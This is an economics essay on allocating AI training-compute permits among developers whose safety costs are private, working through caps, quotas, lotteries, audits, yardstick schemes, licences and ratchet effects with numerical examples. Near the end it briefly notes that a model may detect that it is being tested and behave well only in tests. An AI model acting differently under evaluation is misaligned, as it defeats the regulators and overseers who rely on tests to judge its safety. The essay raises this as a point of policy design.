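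|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.5 and 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 and 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 and 3 | 1 |

The high-cost developer loses no compute until the limit falls below 6. In every row, it trains more than it would if a fully informed regulator divided the same total.

A low limit can still drive the high-cost developer out of the market if it has fixed costs. Suppose each developer must also pay 17 for audits. With a limit of 5, the high-cost developer earns 17.5 before audit costs, so it stays. With a limit of 4, it earns only 16 and leaves, while its rival earns 24 and stays. Amador and Bagwell found that firms are excluded in a similar way in monopoly regulation, although the regulator there caps the price to increase output rather than reduce it. The cap the regulator would choose if firms could not leave would cause the highest-cost firms to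 lose money, so it must either raise the cap or let some of them leave.

Equal limits also give developers a reason to split up. If the low-cost developer became two companies and the regulator shared 10 permits equally among three applicants, those two companies would hold about 6.7 permits between them.

### Letting developers choose below a cap

A cap leaves developers free to train less. Economists call this arrangement delegation, because the regulator decides which choices to permit and lets the better-informed party pick one. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, work out when the regulator can do no better than a simple cap.

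Suppose each unit of training does harm of 0.5 to other people, and a developer's safety cost is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4. A developer with a cost of *c* wants to train 10 − *c* units, and the regulator wants it to train half a unit less. The best cap is 7 units. Developers with costs above 3 want less than that, so the cap doesn't restrain them and they train half a unit too much. Those with lower costs all train 7 units, while the regulator wants them to train between 6.5 and 7.5, depending on their costs. The best cap is the average of the amounts the regulator wants from the developers the cap restrains, which here is 7.

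The best cap falls as the harm per unit of compute rises, which leaves developers less choice. Once harm reaches 1 per unit, the best cap restrains every developer. At 2 per unit, which is also the permit price in an auction with honest bids, the best cap is 5, the same as an equal split.

Also forbidding some amounts below the cap would not help the regulator. If it banned everything between 6 and 6.5 units, a developer that wanted 6.1 would drop to 6 and one that wanted 6.4 would go up to 6.5. Average training would stay the same, but developers would end up further from the right amounts for their costs.

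Amador and Bagwell show that a cap remains the best policy in a wider range of cases. It is enough that:

- the developer always wants to train more than the regulator would like;
- the harm from a given amount of training does not depend on the developer's private information;
- low safety costs are at least as common as high ones;
- the developer's profit does not curve more than twice as sharply as the regulator's own measure of value.

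They use the theory to explain trade agreements, in which governments agree on maximum tariffs and often charge less.

The answer changes if there are only two possible costs. With harm of 0.5 per unit, the regulator would like the low-cost developer to train 7.5 units and the high-cost one 5.5. If developers had to train exactly one of those two amounts, each would pick the right one, since the high-cost developer wants 6, which is closer to 5.5 than to 7.5. But a permit lets its holder train less than the full amount, so the high-cost developer would ask for 7.5 and use 6. A government worried about AI is unlikely to force anyone to train more than they want to, so it would probably have to settle for a cap.

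### A hard quota when the developer learns as it goes

A developer may also know more than the regulator about how dangerous its models are. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that gradually and privately learns whether its technology is beneficial or harmful. This problem differs from the permit problem because the private information concerns harms and benefits, not safety costs, and the regulator can charge a tax. The best policy still includes a hard limit on quantity.

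In the model, the developer decides how far to take its research, which could mean how many operations it uses in training, and it cannot undo research already done. For any given estimate of the danger, it wants to go further than the regulator wants, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm. The regulator announces in advance how much tax the developer will owe at each level of research. It has no idea how quickly the developer will learn about the danger, if at all, so it judges each tax schedule by the worst result that any pattern of learning could produce.

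By this standard, the best schedule has a fixed fee to begin, no further tax up to a quota, and a prohibitive tax beyond it. The quota maximises the combined payoff to the developer and the regulator, given what both know at the start. The fee equals the developer's entire expected gain, at that point, from reaching the quota.

If the developer learns nothing, it pays the fee and continues to the quota. Learning cannot make it worse off, because it can ignore what it learns, so it will still be willing to pay. If bad news persuades it to stop early, the regulator will prefer that too, because the regulator is always more cautious than the developer. The quota prevents it from going further in response to good news. The regulator's worst case is therefore that the developer learns nothing. No other schedule could guarantee the regulator more, because this one gives it the whole combined gain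 even in that case.

A policy without a quota can fail badly. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each unit of research if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. Once it is slightly more than 50% confident that the technology is beneficial, it will do as much research as it can. If the public's loss from a harmful technology grows with the square of the amount of research, the expected damage has no upper limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the worst pattern of learning is typically one in which a disaster could happen at any time, and each stage without one makes the developer just confident enough to continue. A tax at a constant rate does not limit the expected damage, but one that rises steeply enough does. Wei and Zou recommend a rising tax for a monopolist that the regulator can tax but not subsidise. Under simple conditions, the firm pays no tax if its price is below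 a benchmark, and above that the tax rate rises with the price, possibly to a prohibitive level.

A fee combined with a quota also works if the regulator is unsure of the developer's payoff, which could include its safety cost. Suppose the regulator knows that each unit of training does harm of 2, but not whether a developer's safety cost is 2 or 4. If it cares only about harm and revenue and plans for the worst case, it designs its rule around the high-cost developer and sets a quota of 4 units and a fee of 16. Four units is the efficient amount for that developer, and the fee takes all its profit. A low-cost developer keeps a profit of 8 but also has to stop at 4 units, although a fully informed regulator would let it train 6.

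In Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposal, a regulator that is also learning should raise the quota as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lower it as it becomes more worried. It should respond only to its own evidence, because even a developer that truthfully reports becoming more confident may want to take risks that the regulator would not.

### Lotteries, paperwork and taking turns

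A lottery can give low-cost developers more compute on average without giving anyone a reason to lie. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin and lets the winner take as many of the 10 permits as it wants, leaving the rest for the loser. This assumes the winner doesn't take permits it can't use just to keep them from its rival. The low-cost developer gets 8 permits if it wins and 4 if it loses, while the high-cost developer gets 6 or 2. Their averages are 6 and 4, which match the efficient allocation.

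The lottery produces a total net value of 42 whoever wins, compared with 45 from an equal split. Each further unit is worth less to a developer than the last, so a developer gains less from a lucky draw than it loses from an unlucky one. The low-cost developer's expected net value rises from 27.5 under an equal split to 28 under the lottery, while the high-cost developer's falls from 17.5 to 14.

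Amador and Bagwell note that in simple models like this one, a random allocation has the same effect as making people waste resources to get what they want, for instance by filling in pointless forms. Waste can replace a payment because it discourages false claims, but nobody receives what is wasted. In the example, waste helps only if low costs are uncommon. Suppose one developer in four has a cost of 2 and the rest have a cost of 4. When the two reports differ, the regulator could allocate 5.5 permits to the developer reporting 2 and 4.5 to the other, and make anyone who reports a cost of 2 do paperwork that costs them about 0.44. Both types would then report honestly, but expected net value would rise by only about 0.06. If the two costs were equally likely, the paperwork would always waste more than it gained.

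Lotteries make more sense if a model needs a minimum amount of compute to be worth training. Suppose neither developer can use fewer than 6 units. An equal split then wastes the whole cap, while a coin toss yields a net value of 32 or 18, depending on who wins, or 25 on average. A fully informed regulator would choose the low-cost developer and get 32. Massó and Neme use a similar example to show why Sprumont's result needs its assumption about preferences. If small changes in an allocation make no difference to people but a large increase does, giving everyone the same amount can miss a chance to help one person without hurting another.

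The regulator could also let developers take turns. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies how a promise of future allocations can persuade someone to reveal what they need now. Suppose a developer's safety cost is 2 in one year and 4 in another, and it may choose which year to use 6 units and which to use 4. It will use 6 when its cost is 2, for a net value of 46 over the two years, compared with 45 from using 5 each year. If its cost is always 4, the same offer is worth 34, compared with 35 from using 5 each year. So taking turns can reveal when a developer's costs are low, but not which developer has permanently lower costs. It also requires the joint cap to vary from year to year, or the rival to want its extra permits in a different year.

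### Minimum shares of compute

A government could instead regulate how each company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they make public. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise once the government had worked out the details.

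The companies would have to publish the code and results of this safety research, with limited exceptions. The regulator then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models' abilities would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive access would check how the companies used their compute. Companies couldn't buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, since otherwise they could present some of their own research as customer service. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured how quickly capabilities were improving.

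The proposal does not require anyone to report a safety cost. The AI Futures Project also argues that limits on compute apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. This is an advantage over rules that depend on an assessor's judgement, but the same percentage limit burdens some companies more than others.

Consider a company that divides its compute like the laboratory in Gan's model, and another that concentrates on customers:

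| Use of compute | Research-heavy company | Customer-heavy company | Under the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Safety research | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Serving customers | 45% | 80% | 70% |

The research-heavy company has to cut its capability research by nine-tenths and find customers for another quarter of its compute. The customer-heavy company has to cut its capability research by two-thirds and serve its customers with slightly less compute.

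New customers may be hard to find. If a company has 100 units of compute but customers for only 35, it can use 50 units in total without breaking the 70% rule, and only 2.5 of those can go to capability research. In general, a company that meets both minimums exactly can use one unit for capability research for every 14 it uses to serve customers. A developer that publishes its models' weights may do especially badly, because many of its users run the models on their own computers, so they don't count as customers.

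Equal percentages also favour large companies if useful training runs have a minimum size. With a 5% limit on capability research, a company with 1,000 units of compute could use 50 for it, while one with 200 could use 10. If a useful run takes 20 units, only the larger company could do one.

High safety costs matter less under the 25% minimum because it sets how much compute a company uses for safety research, not how safe its models must be. Suppose two companies have 100 units of compute each, and one needs 10 units of safety research to meet a given safety standard while the other needs 30. The minimum makes the first company, which is better at safety work, use 15 units more than it needs, but lets the second stop 5 units short of the standard. A government that wanted both to meet the standard would have to require that separately, and the company with higher safety costs would then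 have to find the extra 5 units.

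## How much a regulator can learn about safety costs

Developers publish some figures on their safety costs, auditors can check others, and costs fall as developers find cheaper methods. It is therefore not quite true that each developer's cost is fixed and known only to that developer, as the argument for a systematic disadvantage assumed. A regulator that knew more about costs would have less reason to hold back permits from high-cost developers.

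### What developers disclose

The most useful figure so far comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic examined its own compute allocation for one week, which Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* dates to 13–20 July. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 6% of the compute used for AI research that week went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%.

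The 6% figure is rough because it relies on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, so a different rule for mixed work could change the figure a lot. The figure may also become outdated quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

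The percentage can be converted into dollars only roughly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that is about $360 million. But some of the internal use was not research, one week in July may not represent six months, and the total leaves out salaries. Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety spending and describes the returns on it as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

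Researchers have measured the cost of some individual safeguards more precisely. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, and found that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. About a year later, Anthropic announced a version that added only about 1%. This drop is good evidence that safety costs are not fixed, although these are inference costs and do not translate directly into a cost per unit of training compute.

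Official estimates are less helpful. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. "High-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants, and a frontier model is a very different product. The estimate is also an average, so it doesn't show which developers would pay more.

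A regulator dividing permits would need figures that compare developers, and none of these do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to make that comparison by estimating how much of the published research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned safety. The version on his site, *safety blogs*, covers 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, which a language model classified based on their titles. Finke warns that one publication means something quite different at each company. A developer could also do a great deal of safety work and publish none of it.

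Even if every developer reported the share of its research compute that goes to safety, the shares would not be comparable. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At those rates, 6% of research compute would be 4.5% of all compute in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

### Why spending does not reveal cost

Suppose the regulator knew exactly what each developer spent on safety. When the regulator wanted revenue, it gave 7 permits to the low-cost developer and 3 to the high-cost one. Their safety bills would be 14 and 12, so the developer with the higher cost per unit would spend less in total. The regulator would need to divide each bill by the compute it covered, and even that would not be enough.

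One reason is that the revenue a developer gives up when it uses compute for safety work never appears as a bill, and that revenue can change quickly. By the figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned about $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 a year later. A dollar of compute moved from customers to safety work therefore cost it about six times as much revenue, although the work itself need not have changed. (These are averages, and the last customer probably pays less than the average one.)

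The other reason is that a developer can influence its own bill. Economists distinguish between hidden cost, which the developer cannot change, and hidden effort, which it can. In the running example, suppose the developers pay 2 and 4 per unit when they try hard to save money, and would pay 6 and 8 with no effort. Reducing the bill by *e* costs a developer *e*²/8 in ways that do not show up in its accounts, such as the attention of engineers who would rather be building models. A developer that pays its whole bill will reduce it by 4, because further effort would cost more than it saves.

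A bill of 4 could now come from a high-cost developer that is trying hard, a low-cost developer that is making half as much effort, or the careful developer described earlier, which spends 2 more than the law requires. A regulator that treated all three as high-cost developers would be wrong about two of them.

### Sharing the bill

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) conclude that a regulator who can see a firm's total cost, but not the reasons for it, should offer the firm a menu of contracts. Some contracts give the firm a large fixed payment and leave it to bear most of its own costs. Others give it a smaller payment and reimburse more of its costs. The firm's choice reveals something about its underlying cost.

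Suppose the government pays a developer to make one unit of compute safe, perhaps through a discount on its permits, and the developer's underlying cost is equally likely to be 6 or 8. If the government reimburses the whole bill, the developer has no reason to save, and the government pays 6 or 8. If the government offers a single fixed price, it has to offer 6 to keep the high-cost developer, which pays a bill of 4 and puts in effort equivalent to another 2. The low-cost developer accepts the same price and keeps 2 after its own bill and effort.

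The government can do better by offering two contracts. The first pays the developer a fixed 5 and leaves it to cover its whole bill. The second pays a fixed 3.5 and reimburses half the bill.

| What the government offers | Low-cost developer: bill | Low-cost developer: profit | High-cost developer: bill | High-cost developer: profit | Average cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
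| One fixed price of 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Choice of two contracts | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5.75 |

The high-cost developer takes the second contract because it would lose 1 under the first. With half its bill reimbursed, it makes only half the effort, so its bill is 6 instead of 4. The low-cost developer would make a profit of 1 under either contract, so it is willing to take the first, where it makes the full effort. A government that knew the underlying costs would pay 5 on average, so the menu eliminates a quarter of the extra amount the government pays under the fixed price because it doesn't know them.

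In Laffont and Tirole's full model, costs can take many values and the menu contains many contracts. The most efficient firms bear their full costs, and less efficient firms bear a smaller share. The menu still works if chance also affects costs, provided the firm is risk-neutral.

Seeing the bills also changes how the high-cost developer is disadvantaged. In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), Laffont and Tirole show that if efficiency and effort affect the cost of every unit in the same way, the regulator can set output from the observed cost alone, without adding anything for the information rent. A compute regulator in that position would stop using virtual costs to divide permits. The high-cost developer would still lose some permits because it makes less effort under its contract, which keeps its observed cost higher.

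Cost-sharing suits frontier AI poorly because the regulator can't easily verify how much a company spends on safety. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If the government reimbursed half of all safety spending, a company would gain 50 cents from every dollar of capability research it passed off as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could confirm that compute goes to safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the required amount of safety compute to allow for those gains. It could also use the estimate to reduce reimbursements, but the estimate would be a matter of judgement, and the company would know more about the gains than the auditor.

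A fixed price avoids the labelling problem but creates a worse one, because the developer keeps everything it saves and can save by testing less thoroughly as well as by working efficiently. The regulator can't tell from the accounts which it did. Where the regulator can't measure the quality of the safety work, it should probably reimburse a larger share of the developer's safety costs than the example suggests and accept some waste.

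### Comparing one developer with another

A regulator that can't tell whether a developer's safety costs are high because of bad luck or lack of effort could compare them with other developers' costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing the price each firm receives on the costs of similar firms instead of its own, so that a firm keeps everything it saves. Shleifer compares this to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which began paying hospitals a standard amount for each diagnosis.

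In the example, the regulator could pay each developer its rival's bill plus 2 for effort. If both have high underlying costs, each reduces its bill to 4 and receives 6. If both have low costs, each receives 4. In both cases the developers break even, so neither earns an information rent. Both make the full effort, and the regulator doesn't need to ask them for their costs.

This works only because the two developers are alike. If one has low costs and the other has high costs, the low-cost developer receives 6 and makes a profit of 2, while the high-cost developer receives 4, loses 2 and would do better to leave. Shleifer's remedy is to adjust the yardstick for differences that the regulator can observe, such as size. A developer whose costs are high for a reason that the regulator can't observe gets no adjustment, so the yardstick still penalises it.

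Two developers can also easily defeat a yardstick by colluding. If both have high costs and agree to make no effort, each has a bill of 8, receives 10 and makes a profit of 2. Such an agreement would be hard to keep secret among a few dozen hospitals in a region, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their staff move between them. A further danger is particular to safety. If one developer cuts corners, its low bill reduces what the regulator pays its rivals, which pressures them to cut corners too.

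### Betting on a rival's cost

Comparing developers' costs can help even when the costs differ. Crémer and McLean (1988) show in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that if bidders' private information is correlated, a seller can often collect the whole value of what it sells, as if it knew that information. This result extends Myerson's example, mentioned earlier.

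This example again uses the regulator that sells 10 permits for revenue, but leaves out effort. Each developer's cost is 2 or 4, and its rival now has the same cost with probability three in four. The regulator uses the efficient allocation and charges each developer the full value of its permits at the cost it reports. This pricing alone would tempt a low-cost developer to claim a cost of 4, because it would expect to receive 4.25 permits and gain 2 on each, or 8.5 in total.

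To stop this, the regulator attaches a bet to any report of 4. The developer wins 4.25 if its rival also reports 4, and loses 12.75 if the rival reports 2. A developer whose cost really is 4 wins three times out of four, so it breaks even on average. A low-cost developer that reports 4 would lose three times out of four, and its average loss of 8.5 would cancel its gain from lying.

The high-cost developer gets 4 permits when its rival has low costs and 5 when its rival also has high costs, as it would if the regulator were fully informed. Neither developer keeps any profit on average. Correlation between developers' costs therefore removes the reason for taking permits from high-cost developers, even if the government cares only about revenue.

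Few economists would recommend using this scheme. A high-cost developer with a low-cost rival pays 28.75 for permits that are worth 16 to it. This could happen one time in four, so many companies would refuse to join, or would go bankrupt and not pay. The bets also grow as the correlation between developers' costs weakens. If the chance that the rival has the same cost is only 55%, the developer has to risk about 49. A regulator that cannot impose such losses has to leave low-cost developers some rent, so it again has a reason to distort the allocation.

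Robert (1991) shows in *Continuity in Auction Design* that when bidders have limited liability or dislike risk, a slight correlation brings the seller only a slight gain. Developers could also collude. If two low-cost developers both claim a cost of 4, each pays 17.5 for 5 permits worth 27.5 and also wins its bet, for a total gain of 14.25. The regulator would also have to know how closely the costs are related, but it has almost no data for estimating this.

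For compute, a milder use of the correlation between developers' costs seems more sensible. If most developers report that a new evaluation is cheap and one reports that it is expensive, the regulator could audit that developer first rather than fine it for being unusual.

### Checking what developers report

Audits are the most direct way to learn about costs. In the first example, if the regulator gives away permits according to reported costs, the high-cost developer could gain 2 by reporting zero. If the regulator checks one report in four and fines liars more than 8, lying is no longer profitable. If it checks only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is more than the permits are worth to the developer. Large fines can replace frequent audits only if developers can pay them.

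Some regulators may have no power to fine. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an allocator who has one indivisible item to give away and can neither charge for it nor fine anyone. Several people want the item, and only they know how much good they would do with it. The allocator can pay to check a claim and can refuse the item to anyone caught lying.

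As in the earlier case, neither developer can use fewer than 6 units, so only one can train. The net value is 32 if that developer's safety cost is 2 and 18 if it is 4. Each developer's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, regardless of the rival's cost. A check costs 3 and always reveals the developer's true cost.

Under the best rule, the regulator picks one of the two developers as the favourite, and can do so arbitrarily if they look alike. The other developer gets the permits if it claims a low cost and the regulator confirms the claim. Otherwise the favourite gets them without being checked.

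| Rule | Average net value after audit costs |
|---|---|
| Give the permits to either developer without checking | 25 |
| Check whoever claims a low cost before giving it the permits | 26.25 |
| Name a favourite and check only the other developer | 27 |
| Regulator already knows both costs | 28.5 |

The favourite rule is better than checking every successful claim because it needs fewer audits. When the other developer has a high cost, the favourite's cost cannot be any higher, so the regulator can give the favourite the permits without an audit.

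Under this rule, a high-cost developer never gets to train unless it is the favourite, in which case it trains half the time. Two developers with the same cost can therefore get very different results because the regulator favours one of them to save on audits.

The regulator also has a reason to favour the developer that costs more to check, because doing so avoids the expense of that check. Developers could therefore gain by keeping confusing accounts. A real regulator should charge such developers for the extra cost of auditing them, or refuse to make them the favourite, even if this makes the allocation slightly worse in the short run.

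### What auditors could see

The model assumes that a check reveals the truth. Current commitments to outside scrutiny are more modest, although they go further than anything developers accepted a few years ago. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how compute is divided. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that his company would match this.

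The same month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on internal teams to make sure that controls work and on independent auditors to assess them. Gan observes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Auditors would therefore have no required amount to check.

The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access an auditor could have to a company. At the lowest, the auditor uses only public information. At higher levels, it can ask questions or have the company run tests, then use the company's systems as an employee would. It could also work inside the company full time, or attach devices to the data-centre network to measure how the company uses its compute. The group suggests using AI systems as auditors for some of this, because the company can protect its secrets by shutting them down and erasing their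 memory afterwards.

An embedded auditor could probably establish how much compute a developer used for a given piece of safety work, but would find it harder to establish what the work had to cost. The auditor would have to judge whether a better-run team could have done it with half the compute, and what the company would otherwise have done with the chips. In the earlier example, the auditor could observe the cost of 4 and still not know which type of developer had incurred it.

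Judgements about risk raise a similar difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Experts can be fairly confident of a conclusion without the proof needed to justify taking permits away from a company that disputes it.

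### Licences that unsafe developers would not buy

A regulator may be able to test results instead of measuring costs. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design licences that lead non-compliant developers to stay out of the market voluntarily. A developer pays an entry fee, and its licence then caps the price of its service. The cap depends on how the model performs in a test, and the regulator does not look inside the model.

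Suppose a rule requires a model to answer safely more than 90% of the time. A licence to enter the market costs 9, and the developer may charge 10 if the model passes a randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model is safe 95% of the time expects to earn 9.5, so it enters. One whose model is safe 85% of the time expects to earn 8.5, so it stays out. Each developer bases this decision on its own knowledge of its model, which is better than the regulator's.

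Singh and colleagues prove that a licence scheme can exclude every non-compliant developer and attract every compliant one only if mixing non-compliant models never produces a compliant result and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary. The first condition can fail when there are several requirements. Suppose dangerous biological answers and dangerous hacking answers must each stay below 6% of the total. One model gives 10% of the first kind and none of the second, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. A developer that switches between them at random, using each half the time, gives 5% of each and passes, although it has not made either model safer. The regulator cannot exclude this developer without also excluding an honest one whose single model gives 5% of each.

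A checklist of separate requirements can therefore be impossible to enforce perfectly even if each item is enforceable alone. The regulator can tighten the rule until no mixture passes, but it will then reject some compliant developers.

Under the scheme, a compute regulator would not have to ask developers what safety costs, because each developer would compare its own cost with the value of a licence, but the regulator would still need to know something about those costs to set the fee. In the model, a compliant developer enters whenever its expected revenue exceeds the fee, whereas in practice it would also have to pay for the safety work. In the numbers above, the expected revenue of the developer with the 95% model exceeds the fee by only 0.5, so an extra safety cost of 1 would keep it out even though its model complies. To let high-cost developers in, the regulator would have to leave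 a wider margin between expected revenue and the fee, and the right margin would depend on their costs.

Singh and colleagues also assume that one developer's result does not depend on what others do, which is not true when developers share a cap. The test also has to resemble normal use, because otherwise a developer whose model behaves well only in tests would wrongly receive a licence. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a model's potential to detect that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety.

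### Why a developer may hide a low cost

The analysis so far covers a single round of allocation, but a permit scheme would run for years, and a developer that reveals a low cost in the first year may face stricter terms in the second. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the way Soviet planners raised a factory's target once it had shown what it could produce. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analyse it in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

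Suppose the regulator wants revenue and believes each developer's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, independently of the others. A low-cost developer that reports honestly expects a profit of 7 in the first year. In the second year the regulator knows its cost and charges it the full value of its permits, so it makes no profit. If the developer instead claims a cost of 4 in the first year, it still expects 7 that year, because the scheme was designed to make lying only just unprofitable. But in the second year the regulator thinks its cost is high, gives it 4.5 permits on average and charges it 9 less than they are worth to it, so it expects to earn 9 more over the two years by lying.

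The regulator could offer an extra 9 in the first year to anyone who reports a cost of 2, but a high-cost developer would then be tempted to report 2 as well. It would lose 5 on the permits, collect the 9, and refuse to buy any permits in the second year, for a gain of 4. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, call this strategy "take the money and run". It can prevent the regulator from separating the two types completely in the first year, or make doing so too expensive.

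High-cost developers may benefit from this at first. If every low-cost developer claims a cost of 4, the regulator can't use the reports to tell low-cost developers from high-cost ones, and it may as well give each developer 5 permits. A high-cost developer then has one more permit than under the efficient allocation and two more than a revenue-seeking regulator would have given it in a single year.

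The greater danger is to safety research. A developer that finds a way to make safeguards much cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, might not disclose it if the government would respond by raising its permit price or safety requirement. The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety compute has a similar problem, because it would rise once the early arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability research. A company that made the initial 5% work well would have to give up another 20% sooner.

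A regulator can avoid the ratchet if it can commit to its terms for the whole period. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, find that when a firm's cost never changes, the regulator does best to promise the same terms every year and keep to them, even after learning the cost. A low-cost developer would then earn 7 each year and have no reason to lie. British utility regulators have tried a limited form of this promise by fixing price caps for about five years at a time.

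It would be unwise for a government to promise to leave a compute cap unchanged for five years, because AI develops too quickly. It could instead pass a law that lets the regulator change the cap whenever the risks change, but forbids it to use a developer's past cost reports to set that developer's later prices or safety requirements. Developers would have to trust the next government to keep that law.

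## How permits change the race between developers

We have assumed so far that one developer's permits affect its rival only by leaving fewer permits for the rival under the cap. In practice, a rival with more compute may take a developer's customers, or it may build a model dangerous enough to hurt everyone. Either possibility changes what developers would pay for permits, and the second may also change who should get them.

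### Paying to keep permits from a rival

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but both feared that another country would buy them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling its nuclear weapons, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) uses this case to introduce auctions in which a sale harms the losing bidders.

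In such an auction, the amount a buyer will pay depends on who would get the object otherwise. Suppose a government offers two developers a licence for a single very large training run. The licence is worth 10 to its holder and costs the other developer 6 in lost business. The government announces that if either developer refuses to take part, the other will get the licence. A developer that refuses would therefore lose 6, so it would pay up to 16 for the licence, which is the 10 it would gain plus the 6 it would avoid losing.

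If the lost business were 12 instead of 6, the government could make more by not selling the licence. It could charge each developer 12 for keeping the licence from its rival and collect 24, whereas a sale would bring in 22.

Buyers who don't get the object still pay when buyers have private information. One of the paper's examples has two buyers. The object's value to each buyer, and the harm that selling to one does to the other, are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller does best by refusing to sell to anyone who values the object at less than 0.75, whereas the cutoff would be 0.5 if the sale did no harm. Every buyer pays at least 0.375, including those with no chance of winning.

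A government that sold permits this way would be close to running a protection racket. It would also undermine the assumption that every developer earns the same if it refuses to take part, because the government could now choose how much a developer loses by refusing.

A milder version can happen in an ordinary auction. In the running example, suppose each unit the low-cost developer trains reduces the high-cost developer's profit by 1, with no effect in the other direction. If all 10 permits are sure to sell, each permit the high-cost developer buys keeps its rival from training one unit. The high-cost developer will therefore pay 7 − *q* for its next permit instead of 6 − *q*. If both developers bid honestly, the price rises from 2 to 2.5, and the high-cost developer gets 4.5 permits instead of 4.

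This division also maximises the developers' combined profit, so two bidders can correct for the harm they do to each other. The regulator may still not want this correction, because nobody in the auction bids on behalf of the public. If the high-cost developer loses money because customers prefer its rival's model, those customers benefit from the rival's training, and the high-cost developer is paying to avoid competition. The correction is also less reliable with three or more developers, because each would rather let another pay to keep permits away from the most damaging one.

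### Which developer to help

Jensen and colleagues' two equations for how safety costs grow with compute come from a model of a race. Each developer buys compute, and its chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer bears a cost. A developer with safety *s* avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). In one version of the model every developer can cause a disaster, and in the other only the winner can.

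The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer. The program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, finds each developer's best response to the others' spending, and repeats until no developer would change its spending. They tested their claims at a finite number of parameter values, and they describe the results as robust observations about the model, not mathematical theorems.

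Their first claim concerns identical developers that all pay the same price for compute. A higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, that is, if doubling both kinds of compute would make a model less safe. Otherwise, the higher price leads developers to cut safety so much that the lower performance doesn't make up for it. A compute cap also makes compute more expensive, so it could have the same side effect. Conditional permits prevent cuts to the safety work they require, but not to extra work that developers would have done voluntarily.

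The second claim is that a large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. That developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety. A small discount can make a disaster more likely. The claim assumes that developers care about performance only because it helps them win. A developer that values a better model for its own sake would also spend some of its discounted compute on performance.

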